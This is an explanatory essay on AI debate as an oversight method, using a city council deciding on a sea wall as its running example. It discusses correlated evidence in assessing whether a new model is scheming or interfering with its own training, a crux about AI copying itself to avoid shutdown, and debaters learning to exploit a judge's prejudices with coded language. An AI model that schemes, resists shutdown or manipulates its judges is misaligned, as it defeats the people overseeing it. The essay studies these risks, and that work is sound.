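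The council will rarely know whether ten studies are independent, and even a slight doubt matters a great deal. Suppose each study had an 80 percent chance of its result if the melting will keep speeding up and a 40 percent chance if it won't. The table shows what the council should conclude from ten studies that agree, depending on how likely it thinks it is that all ten repeat the same evidence.

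| Chance that all ten studies repeat the same evidence | Probability that the melting will keep speeding up |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99% |
| 1% | 74% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 100% | 17% |

The probability falls so quickly because, with these figures, ten independent studies would all agree on a wrong answer only about 0.01 percent of the time, while ten copies of one study would do so 40 percent of the time. So if the conclusion is wrong, the most likely explanation by far is that the studies overlap, even if an overlap seemed improbable at first.

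This gives an honest Bob a strong argument, but a dishonest Bob can use it too. Even if the studies are independent, he only has to persuade the council that there is a 10 percent chance of hidden overlap, and Alice may find it hard to prove there is none.

Evidence can also depend on other evidence in ways that are harder to spot. Kovařík and Carey describe an extreme case, like a light with ten switches, where flipping any one turns the light on or off. Someone who knows the positions of nine switches still can't tell whether the light is on, so the judge in the model stays at 50 percent unless one debater has time to reveal every switch. If the judge instead expects nearly all the switches to be down, each one found to be up swings the judge from near certainty in one answer to near certainty in the other.

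In a milder case that could easily come up at the harbor, rising readings from a tide gauge support Alice until the council learns that the pier under the gauge is sinking. The sinking makes every reading from the gauge weaker evidence of a rising sea, though it is not itself evidence against one.

### Judging whether a new AI model is safe

Bowkis and colleagues argued in May 2026 that problems like these could make debate fail on one of the tasks AI developers most want it for. Their example is a developer that uses AI agents to research whether its next model is safe. Somebody has to combine the findings into one probability that the new model is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal).

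Suppose the agents write ten papers, each with some evidence that the model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, scheming looks very unlikely. But all ten may assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. If that theory is wrong, none of the papers is good evidence, and the risk is much higher than the assessment implies.

Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect such overlap. The agents share training data and often weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Human reviewers share biases, and researchers in a field tend to use the same methods and assumptions. Some overlaps are obvious, as when two papers use the same technique, but others are harder to see. A group of papers can be dependent even if every pair in it is independent, as with the light switches. The pattern of dependence can also change suddenly. If the new model learns to interfere with its own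 training, every paper that assumed it couldn't becomes unreliable at once.

Bowkis and colleagues see two obstacles for debate. The first is that splitting up the safety question produces smaller questions that still require judgment. One might be how much an experiment on a different model, built to have a known flaw, reveals about the new model. Experts may disagree about that, and a wrong answer undermines every assessment that cites the experiment. The second obstacle is combining the answers. Debate usually treats a claim as a deductive argument, so the answers to the parts settle the whole. Here each answer is a probability, the probabilities are correlated, and they conclude that no existing method combines them satisfactorily.

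An agent could pick out a few key papers so that there is less to combine, but people would have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having an agent write a few new papers that capture what a large body of research has found. The agent's score would depend on how well another agent could predict the original conclusions from the new papers. Reviewers would have less to read, but an error that all the original papers share could pass into the new ones.

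Readers who replied to a summary of the paper by Bowkis and colleagues recognized the problem from finance. Before the 2008 crisis, analysts priced bundles of loans using correlations from a period when house prices had only risen. Each model fitted its data, but the combined bets failed when prices fell. One reader argued that better ways to combine the evidence would probably not have helped, because nobody involved had a reason to question where the evidence came from.

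Another reader thought the paper exaggerated the danger of false confidence. People already give less weight to work they don't fully trust, so millions of AI-written papers might persuade them only as much as thousands of human ones. The main harm would then be wasted effort. This is a fair point about how people read, but giving every study a little less weight does not correct for overlap. If the council counts each of Alice's ten studies as multiplying the odds by 1.5 instead of 2, it still reaches 85 percent. If the studies all repeat the same evidence, the right answer is 17 percent or less.

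### Making the overlap part of the debate

A debate can help even when the smaller questions are hard. Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting up a task is useful if people can judge each part more reliably than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often this is true. It seems true of some questions about overlap. The council can read two studies to find out whether they used the same measurements. Judging whether two methods share a doubtful assumption takes an expert, but it is probably still easier than judging the future of an ice sheet.

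Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point. In their version of debate, a debater normally loses if the opponent exposes one flaw, even if the other points stand. This is too harsh for weak evidence, since nearly every study has some flaw. If Alice states her confidence, Bob can attack a weak point only if she has overstated it. If she says that a small study raises the odds by a tenth, he gains nothing by complaining that the study is small.

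They wanted experiments before anyone relied on this, because people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge. Slight exaggerations are a particular worry. If each of ten independent studies multiplies the odds by 1.5 and Alice says 2, she makes a probability of 85 percent look like 99 percent, and a judge may be unable to tell 1.5 from 2 for any one study. Separate confidence figures also leave out any overlap between the studies. Alice could state the right figure for every study taken alone and still reach 99 percent when the correct answer is 17 percent.

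The debaters can fix this by stating what each study adds to the ones before it. If all ten repeat the same evidence, the first study multiplies the odds by 2 and each later one multiplies them by 1. By the rules of probability, if each of these figures is correct, they multiply to the correct total, however the studies depend on each other. So if Alice's total is wrong, at least one of her figures is wrong, and Bob again has something to attack. He can say the second study adds nothing because it uses the same measurements as the first, and Alice has to answer him.

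In principle, this makes zoom-in work again. The end claim might be that the seventh study would still double the odds for someone who has read the other six. The council can settle this by looking at the studies if they share their data, but if they share only a way of thinking about ice, the council has to make a kind of judgment that few people have practiced.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow for dependence in another way in the July 2026 version of prover-estimator debate. Bob gives a probability for every possible combination of true and false parts, so he can say that ten studies are probably all right or all wrong. But ten parts already have 1,024 combinations, so the method can handle only a few parts at a time.

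Their stability condition also offers some protection. In the earlier example of the drug studies, the 4 percent limit on the chance of a wrong conclusion holds even if all the errors come from one shared mistake, as long as each study has only a 1 percent chance of being wrong. But if a shared mistake has a 30 percent chance of occurring, every study is at least 30 percent likely to be wrong. Four times 30 percent is more than 100 percent, so the limit no longer guarantees anything.

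These methods also need a rule for combining the parts. Li and colleagues assume that everyone agrees on a simple rule before the debate starts, such as accepting a claim if most papers support it. That rule counts ten papers based on the same measurements as ten votes. If each paper is correct and supports the claim, Bob has no false vote to find, even if the whole majority comes from one set of measurements. He would have to challenge the rule itself, which the debate takes as given.

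Alice could instead draw a diagram of what depends on what, with arrows from the shared measurements to all ten studies. Bob could then object that an arrow is missing. Kovařík and Carey suggest modeling debates with such diagrams, called Bayesian networks, but warn that they are hard to obtain and take a lot of computation. Engineers have proposed using them to combine evidence about safety. One reader who replied to Bowkis and colleagues had been building a simpler tool that displays the datasets and assumptions research projects share, but had not yet found a version good enough to adopt.

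All of this depends on a debater noticing the overlap. Alice and Bob are usually copies of one model, so an assumption that Alice finds too obvious to mention may seem just as obvious to Bob. Using models from different companies may not help much. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for making the reasoning of AI agents easier to audit, treats even those models as strongly correlated because their training texts overlap. It recommends giving their agreement little weight unless they also produce new, audited evidence. If Alice and Bob both accept that the ten studies are independent, the council learns little more than it would if only one of them had said so.

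## Forecasts and distant consequences

Many claims that nobody can check today will have an answer later. For AI debate, it matters whether the answer comes soon enough to help people decide which debaters and judges to trust. In the sea wall dispute, some claims will be answered soon, some late, and some never.

| Claim about the harbor | When the answer comes | What the council can do with it |
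|---|---|---|
| The sea will rise at least 1 centimeter by the end of 2027 | Early 2028 | Score this debate along with many others like it |
| The sea will rise at least 20 centimeters by 2050 | 2050 | Learn whether a decision made 24 years earlier rested on a good forecast |
| Building now will have prevented $2 billion of flood damage by 2100 | Never | Compare estimates, but not check them |

### Forecasts that resolve soon

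Forecasting questions whose answers become known within months allow a better test of debate than most of the experiments described so far. Two AI systems argue about whether an event will happen, and a weaker judge estimates its probability. Once the outcome is known, the experimenters score the judge's forecasts made with and without debate. Since nobody has the answer during the debate, the honest side can't win by finding the right passage in a document.

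AI systems now forecast well enough to make such a test worthwhile. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. An AI debater could therefore know more about an upcoming event than the human judge.

Very few experiments have come close to this design. The closest is in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025), which used 202 questions from a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. Three AI models each made a forecast, read the others' forecasts and reasoning, and then forecast again. The researchers scored the median of the three forecasts with log loss, which penalizes a forecast more the less probability it gave to the actual outcome.

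| Group | Log loss before sharing | Log loss after sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Three different models, same information | 0.501 | 0.481 |
| Three different models, different information | 0.475 | 0.453 |
| Three copies of one model, same information | 0.525 | 0.545 |
| Three copies of one model, different information | 0.517 | 0.525 |

Lower scores are better. Only the change in the first row was statistically significant, and it would not remain so under a strict correction for four comparisons. It is also small, equivalent to raising the typical probability given to the true outcome from about 60.6 to 61.8 percent. Copies of one model did not improve after reading each other's forecasts. AI debate also normally uses two copies of one model, but it gives them opposing goals, which might produce arguments that cooperating copies would miss.

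The models in this experiment shared forecasts cooperatively and had no judge to persuade. They also had little useful information to give each other. The researchers gave them summaries of other forecasters' comments, but these did not make the initial forecasts more accurate. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about debates in which one side has found something important that the judge doesn't know.

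Discussion can also make AI models less accurate. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) tested several models on determining the outcomes of questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. The models were right 83.4 percent of the time when they voted independently, with confident votes counting more, but only about 76 percent when they discussed the question first. The researchers attribute the drop to confidently wrong models persuading models that had been right. The models were judging past events rather than forecasting, but a judge of forecasts could be misled in the same way.

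Some research on debates about economic events measures agreement rather than accuracy. In *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality*, Zargari Marandi (2026) had small AI models discuss 20 events and their effect on inflation. The models' estimates converged most when a judge ranked the speakers and silenced the lowest-ranked one in the next round, but they may have converged on a wrong number.

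Researchers can avoid waiting by using questions whose outcomes are already known. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) sets each question at a past date and lets the AI system use only information published before then. For example, the system may have to predict a quarter's economic growth as of a date after the quarter ended but before the government published the figure.

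When a test uses questions that have already resolved, the answer can leak to the model through a search result or its training data. *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that many such tests have this problem. A leak would be especially harmful in a test of debate, because a debater who knew the outcome could steer the judge toward it. Debates about future events avoid this problem, but scoring them requires waiting a few months.

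### Four months of argument about the next century

Experiments on AI debate cannot yet show how well it works for questions that take decades to resolve. The closest evidence comes from debate among people. The nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters, who have an excellent record on questions that resolve within about two years, and experts on threats to humanity. They argued about nuclear war, pandemics, AI and other dangers, and could earn money for persuading others.

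According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 percent. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 20 and 9 percent. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

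In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version of the study, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) consider this puzzling if the participants were carefully weighing faint clues about a distant future. They consider it less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views and feel freer to do so when no result will soon show they were wrong. In support of the second explanation, they found that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.

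That explanation matters for AI debate because a trained debater also responds to feedback. If the judge's verdict is the only feedback it receives, training doesn't reward it for correctly predicting what the tide gauge will show in 2050. But the tournament's format may also have contributed to the lack of movement. Participants who commented on the announcement complained that the written discussions were slow. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the details, while another suspected that strong team identities made people stubborn. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

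### Eighty hours with the other side

In April and May 2023, the institute tried a more intensive format called an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 people who were very worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were not. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the study in *Risk Analysis* in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

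Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, wrote to each other and held video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the skeptics' median estimate of the risk rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments.

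Each group could summarize the other's case well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result. The groups also agreed on much of what they expected to happen. Both thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant intellectual work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450.

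When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of terrible outcomes, such as a collapse in population or well-being, the groups' median forecasts were much closer, at 30 percent for the skeptics and 40 percent for the concerned group. Part of their apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous was therefore about timing.

This disagreement rested on different ideas about what counts as a good reason. The skeptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived, and they gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. One reader of the summary argued that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, because there is no record of such a break to cite. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever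 the reason for making them.

Alice and Bob could easily have the same problem. If Bob trusts the tide gauge and Alice trusts a physicist's theory of melting ice, more facts about the gauge or the theory may not help. The council would have to decide how far to trust theory over past trends, which is harder than the question it asked.

### Does a good short-run record help?

A council that cannot judge the arguments might trust whichever debater has forecast better in the past. The tournament provides a first test of this approach. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared people's accuracy on them with their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, meaning that accurate forecasters were about as worried about the year 2100 as inaccurate ones.

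This means that the short-run record gives little reason to side with either camp. In any case, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. A short-run record may still be useful, since the check covered only 38 questions and no one yet knows whose long-run estimates were better.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slowly changing quantities. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still did not beat extending the trend. For the harbor, extending the trend gives Bob's 17 centimeters. This counts in Bob's favor over the next few years, but the rule is least helpful to a city worried about a sudden departure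 from the trend, because it never predicts one.

The forecasters also made large mistakes in opposite directions. They overestimated progress in green technology, expecting hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper by 2024 than it did, and underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent, of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. If Alice and Bob had shared that mistake, neither would have challenged the other's forecast.

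Both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026 the best of them gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions about the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress more than AI experts had.

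The risk estimates from 2022 and 2023 are out of date. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, experts and superforecasters both expected AI to have a larger effect on society by 2040 than they had nine months earlier, and superforecasters had changed their forecasts more. In the institute's next survey, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, and is described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, both groups now thought it more likely than not that AI would cause a major harmful event by 2050.

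Experts still considered the worst outcomes unlikely. They put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The people and questions differed from those in 2023, so these figures do not show whether that year's skeptics or concerned participants were closer to the truth.

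### What a failure to agree means for AI debate

Neither study tested debate as Irving and colleagues designed it. The participants were peers trying to persuade each other, and there was no neutral judge. In AI debate, Alice only has to convince the council, not Bob, and the council may have no settled view about ice. Someone new to the question might learn a lot from an exchange that changes neither speaker's mind.

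Failing to agree is also different from being wrong. Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people cannot disagree if they start with the same beliefs and their current estimates are common knowledge. But as *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out, the assumption of shared starting beliefs is doubtful in practice.

Good evidence can even widen the gap between people who start with different estimates. Suppose one person puts a risk at 0.1 percent and another at 25 percent, and both then learn something that doubles the odds. If both update correctly, their estimates rise to about 0.2 and 40 percent, and the gap grows from about 25 percentage points to about 40.

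More people have changed their minds in other adversarial collaborations. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of the scientists who had taken part in one said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24 percent reported no change, and the rest said it was complicated. Scientists in these projects can often run an experiment together, but the participants in the study of AI risk could not test their predictions about the year 2100 that way.

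Still, the two studies are discouraging for AI debate in one respect, because the participants in 2023 barely changed their minds even though they had heard the opposing case at length and could explain it. City councillors who already have opinions about the sea wall may do the same. If they do change their minds, nobody will know for decades whether they were right to.

### Trading a distant question for a near one

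Besides arguing, the 2023 participants looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their views on the main question, and preferred ones that would resolve by 2030. A crux can be about any event that people can soon observe and that would tell them something about the distant question, whereas the end claim of a zoom-in is part of the original argument and may be just as distant.

One of the strongest cruxes in the study was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The skeptics found theoretical arguments for such dangers unpersuasive but said that a real demonstration would shift their views. The concerned group would worry less if AI progressed for years without such a finding.

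Some cruxes are better than others, and the value of information measures how much better. It is the amount by which learning the answer to a crux would reduce uncertainty about the main question, on average. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, measure uncertainty in bits:

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

A probability of 50 percent has an uncertainty of 1 bit, and certainty has 0. If *q* is the chance that the answer to the crux is yes, then

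value of information = H(*p*) − *q* H(*p* if yes) − (1 − *q*) H(*p* if no)

Suppose the council gives a 50 percent chance to a rise of at least 20 centimeters by 2050. The table compares three invented cruxes that will each resolve by 2031.

| Crux | Chance of yes | Forecast for 2050 if yes | Forecast for 2050 if no | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sea at the harbor rises at least 4 centimeters in five years | 50% | 80% | 20% | 0.278 bits |
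| A huge ice shelf breaks up | 2% | 95% | 49% | 0.015 bits |
| 2027 is warmer than 2026 | 50% | 55% | 45% | 0.007 bits |

Either result of the harbor reading would reduce the council's uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.722 bits, so the reading's value is 0.278 bits. The breakup of the ice shelf would be the most dramatic news, but it is so unlikely that the council should expect to learn little by waiting for it.

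The forecasts that would follow a yes and a no, weighted by the probability of each answer, must average to the present forecast. The council can apply this in the debate by requiring Alice to say in advance what she would believe after either result. If she would treat a fast rise as evidence of acceleration, she has to let a slow rise count against her, and she cannot explain it away in 2031.

A crux can also bring two people's views closer together. Suppose Alice now gives the 20-centimeter rise an 80 percent chance and Bob gives it 20 percent.

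| Five-year reading at the harbor | Alice | Bob | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet known | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| At least 4 centimeters | 85% | 40% | 45 points |
| Less than 4 centimeters | 60% | 10% | 50 points |

Either result would close between a sixth and a quarter of the gap. The participants in the AI study hoped to find something comparable but did not. The institute expected one of the participants' best cruxes to close about 5 percent of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points that separated the median pair.

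One reason is that the two groups were uncertain about different things. The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about whether researchers would learn to make AI systems behave as intended, while the skeptics' were more often about lethal technologies and AI systems seizing power. Answering one group's question would therefore often not change the other's views. The institute also suggests that people who disagree this much are unlikely to share a single decisive question, because they would already disagree less if they did. Resolving several cruxes together might reduce the disagreement more, but the cruxes overlap, and the study did not measure by how much.

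A crux with a small value can still be fairly informative about a distant outcome. For at least half the participants in each group, some question that would resolve by 2030 was at least 5 to 10 percent as informative as learning for certain whether AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100.

However, cruxes do not remove the uncheckable part of a forecast. The tide gauge will show whether the sea rose 4 centimeters by 2031, but nobody can check before 2050 whether the council was right to raise its forecast from 50 to 80 percent because of that reading. Bob might argue that winds and currents can raise the sea for five years and then lower it again. The debate is then about how much an early reading reveals about the later sea level, which still takes judgment but is probably easier to judge than the later level itself.

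The council also has to vote this year, but the crux won't resolve until 2031. Waiting helps only if the council can postpone part of the decision, for example by building foundations now and choosing the wall's height later. Even then, the answer has to be able to change the decision. If the council would build the wall for any chance above 15 percent, it will build whether the crux moves its forecast to 80 percent or 20, so the best crux in the table doesn't help it decide.

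### Can AI systems find good cruxes?

Dai and colleagues tested eight AI models on 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. For each question, a model read recent news and proposed a crux that should resolve within a particular 30-day period. The researchers then compared the market's average price in the 24 hours before and after the crux resolved. A good crux should coincide with a large change in price.

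The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.016 bits. A moment chosen at random scored 0.007, and the largest price change in each period, which only someone with hindsight could pick, averaged 0.129. For a question that starts at 50 percent, 0.016 bits amounts to moving the forecast to about 57 or 43 percent. More capable models did better, so the newest ones may score higher than those in the study. Market prices can change for unrelated reasons, which makes the scores noisy.

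Small differences in wording can make a crux score much lower. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, traders in a prediction market bet on whether any would be returned by the end of the year. One model's crux was whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another's was whether they would both arrest and charge one. The market moved by 0.135 bits when police arrested two men. By the time formal charges came four days later, traders had already taken most of the news into account, so the second crux scored only 0.002.

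AI models also have trouble identifying what their own forecasts depend on. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, had models repeatedly forecast 59 college basketball games and 15 questions from Metaculus. They then looked for cruxes, the factual questions on which forecasts of the same event disagreed. They also asked models to name the cruxes in advance. The two lists overlapped less than they would have if the cruxes had been shuffled between them at random.

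Before one basketball game, a model named free throws as a possible crux, but its forecasts differed on points such as whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. Looking for cruxes in a single finished forecast worked better but still missed many. For the Metaculus questions, the model naming the cruxes had not seen the search results behind the forecasts, which may partly explain why its cruxes did not match the actual disagreements. In the basketball test, though, it had read all the same reports.

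This is a reason not to ask Alice and Bob to name their crux at the start of the debate. It would be safer to run the debate several times and compare the arguments. Doing so can also reveal that a forecast depends on a fact that can already be checked, like the number of turnovers in an earlier game in the basketball example. If Alice's forecasts vary with which tide gauge she relies on, the council may be able to settle which gauge to rely on now instead of waiting until 2031.

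A crux that the forecasts disagree on may still reveal little about the future. Reber and colleagues did not test whether settling these cruxes made the forecasts more accurate. Debaters trained to win also have a reason to hide a crux that could hurt their case. The opponent can propose that crux instead, but only if it knows what the other side's case depends on.

### Consequences that nobody will observe

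The council can't settle Alice's claim that building the wall now will prevent $2 billion of damage by 2100 just by waiting. It might ask how much damage to expect if it builds the wall and how much if it doesn't. But as with mask mandates, the answers could mislead it, because cities tend to build walls when they expect bad floods.

Alexander describes how an AI forecaster could come closer to identifying cause and effect. It could make a separate forecast for every combination of the other relevant factors, such as the number of storms and how many people live near the harbor, then compare futures that differ only in whether the city built the wall. Ten yes-or-no factors would produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a team of people but feasible for an AI system. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI models about a year earlier, they did much worse on questions like "if this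 happens, how likely is that?" than on ordinary ones. Researchers there expect this to improve gradually.

Debate could help list the factors that affect a forecast. If Alice's estimate ignores that property owners build more houses behind a new wall, Bob can point this out and the council can confirm the omission. But neither debater can show that the list is complete.

The institute is using the computer game Freeciv, in which players build civilizations, to study how well AI forecasts cause and effect. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and replay from that point as often as they like, so they can see what happens with and without the change. The same method would work for debate. Two AI systems could argue about whether a player should have built a wall on a certain turn, a weaker judge could estimate the wall's effect, and the experimenters could replay the game many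 times to see who was right.

Such a test would have an answer key, but the honest debater would have no document to quote. It would show whether debate helps a judge reason about causes in a world with fixed rules that the computer can rerun. It is uncertain how much of that skill would carry over to a real harbor, since nobody has a complete list of the harbor's rules.

Counterfactual claims also differ in how much guesswork they require. Suppose a storm in 2071 raises the water to 3 meters against the outside of the wall, and the market square behind it lies at 2 meters. Engineers could say with some confidence that the square would have flooded without the wall, because they would have measured the water and would need only a short physical argument. They would be much less sure how many people would still have been living around the square in 2071 if it had been flooding since 2040.

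## Debates about values

Suppose Alice and Bob agree about every storm and every dollar of damage until 2100. The council would still have to decide how much today's taxpayers should give up for people not yet born. More facts wouldn't settle that question, and it isn't obvious what it would mean for either debater to be right.

### Choosing for oneself and choosing for others

The debate about where to go on vacation also depends on values, but they cause little trouble there. Irving and colleagues point out that if the judge can rank any two destinations, two statements are enough to find the best one. Alice names a place, and if a better one exists, Bob names it and wins. Alice can therefore win only by naming the best place first. The rest of the debate supplies facts the judge needs to compare the two, such as how long it takes to get a passport.

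*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* follows a different branch of the same debate. Alice objects that Bali is too hot. Bob replies that the judge would rather be too hot than too cold. Alice says Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and Bob points out that it is January. The judge can check the date, and she knows better than anyone whether she minds cold more than heat, so her preference works like a checkable fact. She may be wrong, perhaps because she has never been anywhere humid, but she will find out when she gets there, and her choice affects nobody else.

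The sea wall affects many people who have no seat on the council. Suppose, for simplicity, that the whole $2 billion of flood damage would occur in 2100, 74 years from now. To compare that damage with the wall's $400 million cost, the council can discount it, counting a dollar as worth a little less for each year of delay. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, preventing the damage is worth about $960 million today, so the wall easily pays for itself. At 5 percent, it is worth only about $54 million. The wall is worth its cost only if the rate is below about 2.2 percent.

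Some reasons for discounting are factual. Later residents may be richer, or the city could invest the money instead. Alice and Bob can debate those points as they debated the tide gauge. But a councillor may also choose a high rate because she thinks the city owes people less the later they live, and another councillor may disagree after hearing the same evidence. In the vacation debate, the judge's preferences settled the matter once the facts were clear, but here Alice and Bob are arguing about the preferences themselves.

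### What would make a verdict wrong?

Irving and Askell use the judge's own reflective equilibrium as their standard. A verdict could be wrong by this standard, meaning that the judge would take it back if she had full information, unlimited time to think and an understanding of her biases.

A debate can bring a judge closer to reflective equilibrium by showing her what her principles imply. If a councillor discounts everything at 5 percent, Alice can point out that one death today then counts as much as 37 deaths in 2100. A councillor who can't accept that might lower her rate, or discount money but not lives. By this standard, her original verdict was an error if it rested on a principle that she gave up once she saw what it implied.

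Nobody can observe what conclusion unlimited reflection would reach, and there may not be a single one. A councillor who hears about the 37 deaths first may settle on a different rate from one who first hears what the tax would do to poor families. Irving and Askell are unsure whether reflective equilibrium is well defined for real people. They cite the economist Robert Sugden's objection that a human being is not a perfectly rational agent trapped inside an error-prone psychological shell. They still think debate is useful, because arguments can change the minds of people who rely on intuition and emotion and have inconsistent values.

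The standard could instead be the considered view of a group. Irving and Askell give the example of a trust game, in which an investor hands money to a trustee, who decides how much to return. In one community, the right thing may be to return at least half, while another community may have a different answer. A researcher can find out a community's answer by asking earlier players how much a trustee should return, but not by asking how much most trustees do return.

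For the sea wall, the group might be everyone who lives in the city. The council could learn from a debate what families in the harbor district would give up to stay there, or why renters and owners see the tax differently. The council would be wrong if it misread what informed residents want, even if no councillor ever regretted the vote. Theorists use a similar standard when they define the answer to an end claim as whatever human raters would say.

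A group's considered view is hard to collect, and for future groups, such as the residents of 2100, it is impossible. In their 2026 study of factual questions, Carro and colleagues also combined judges into groups. Majority votes by people who had each read a debate were right 62.5 percent of the time, up from 43.1 percent before the debate. In a separate condition, people discussed the question with each other after reading, and their accuracy barely changed. When groups of three AI judges had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 percent. A judge in the minority was about ten times as likely to change its answer as one in the majority. If a council talks until everyone agrees, its answer may mainly reflect which side had more members at the start.

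Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, there may be a fact about what present residents owe to later ones, and the whole city could be wrong about it, as many past societies were about slavery. A debate could still help by exposing a bad argument. But if the judge, both debaters and the public shared an error, nobody would notice it. No experiment could correct them in the way that the Michelson–Morley experiment helped correct physicists about the aether. Irving and Askell take no side on whether moral facts exist, but observe that nobody can yet train an AI system to aim at them.

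The judge's instructions should specify which standard applies, because the standard affects which arguments are relevant. A survey showing that 70 percent of residents would accept a higher tax is central evidence about the group's view. It may also influence a councillor's own reflective view if she takes her neighbors' opinions seriously, but it provides very little evidence about whether a moral duty exists.

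### Asking which answer is better

The OpenAI team that had people debate physics puzzles stopped asking judges which answer was true and instead asked which was better, because the team thought truth can be ambiguous. For example, "The king of France is bald" is hard to call true or false because France has no king. Comparing answers also helps an honest debater whose opponent makes true but misleading statements, because the honest debater can make the next round about which answer is better in light of everything said so far.

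This suits value questions because the council can decide whether building now is better than waiting until 2040 without settling whether "the city owes protection to its future residents" is true.

But judges also need a standard for what counts as "better". Building may be better for the residents of 2100, while waiting may be better for a family that can't afford the tax. People want a correct explanation in physics, so the true answer is usually also the better one. When the debate is about values, a judge may call an answer better just because it would require nothing of her.

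Comparing answers in pairs may also produce no best answer. Suppose the council has three members and considers a third option, moving residents inland.

| Councillor | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Build | Wait | Move |
| Ben | Wait | Move | Build |
| Carla | Move | Build | Wait |

Building beats waiting by two votes to one, waiting beats moving, and moving beats building. Whatever Alice proposes, Bob can propose something that a majority prefers, so the debater who answers second always wins. The mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in the 18th century. They can arise even when each councillor's ranking is consistent, so the two-statement method for finding the best vacation can fail when the judge is a group.

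### Does debate correct a biased judge or exploit the bias?

The main objection to using debate for value questions is that debaters learn to use whatever persuades the judge, including appeals to prejudice. Suppose the judge is a councillor who looks down on the people of the harbor district. A debater could win her over by hinting that they would waste city money. If such hints keep winning debates, training will make debaters use them more. Irving and Askell worry about a subtle version, in which an AI system learns to phrase policy arguments in coded racial language because that language sounds more convincing.

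Debate would amplify good judgment in judges above the suspected threshold of ability, and bias in judges below it. Majority voting has a threshold too. If 11 judges decide independently, the majority is right about 75 percent of the time when each judge is right 60 percent of the time, but only about 25 percent of the time when each is right 40 percent of the time.

Defenders of debate reply that an opponent can expose the bias. Alice can ask the councillor whether she would spend the money if the flood threatened her own street. This should work if the councillor is willing to correct a prejudice once she notices it, but it won't work if she already knows about the prejudice and sees nothing wrong with it.

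Most of the evidence on amplification comes from factual questions. In the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, the AI judge Claude Sonnet 4 behaved as the amplifier model predicts. Debate made it slightly more accurate when the researchers had given it true general beliefs, from 91.4 to 93.4 percent, and less accurate when they had given it false ones. Consultancy had the opposite effect, lowering accuracy from 92 to 75 percent for judges with true beliefs and raising it from 11 to 21 percent for judges with false ones, perhaps because a lone consultant can pull a judge toward either answer.

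Other AI judges did not all follow this pattern. Three of four other commercial models that started with false beliefs became more accurate after debates. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy improved the most, from 3.5 to 20.2 percent.

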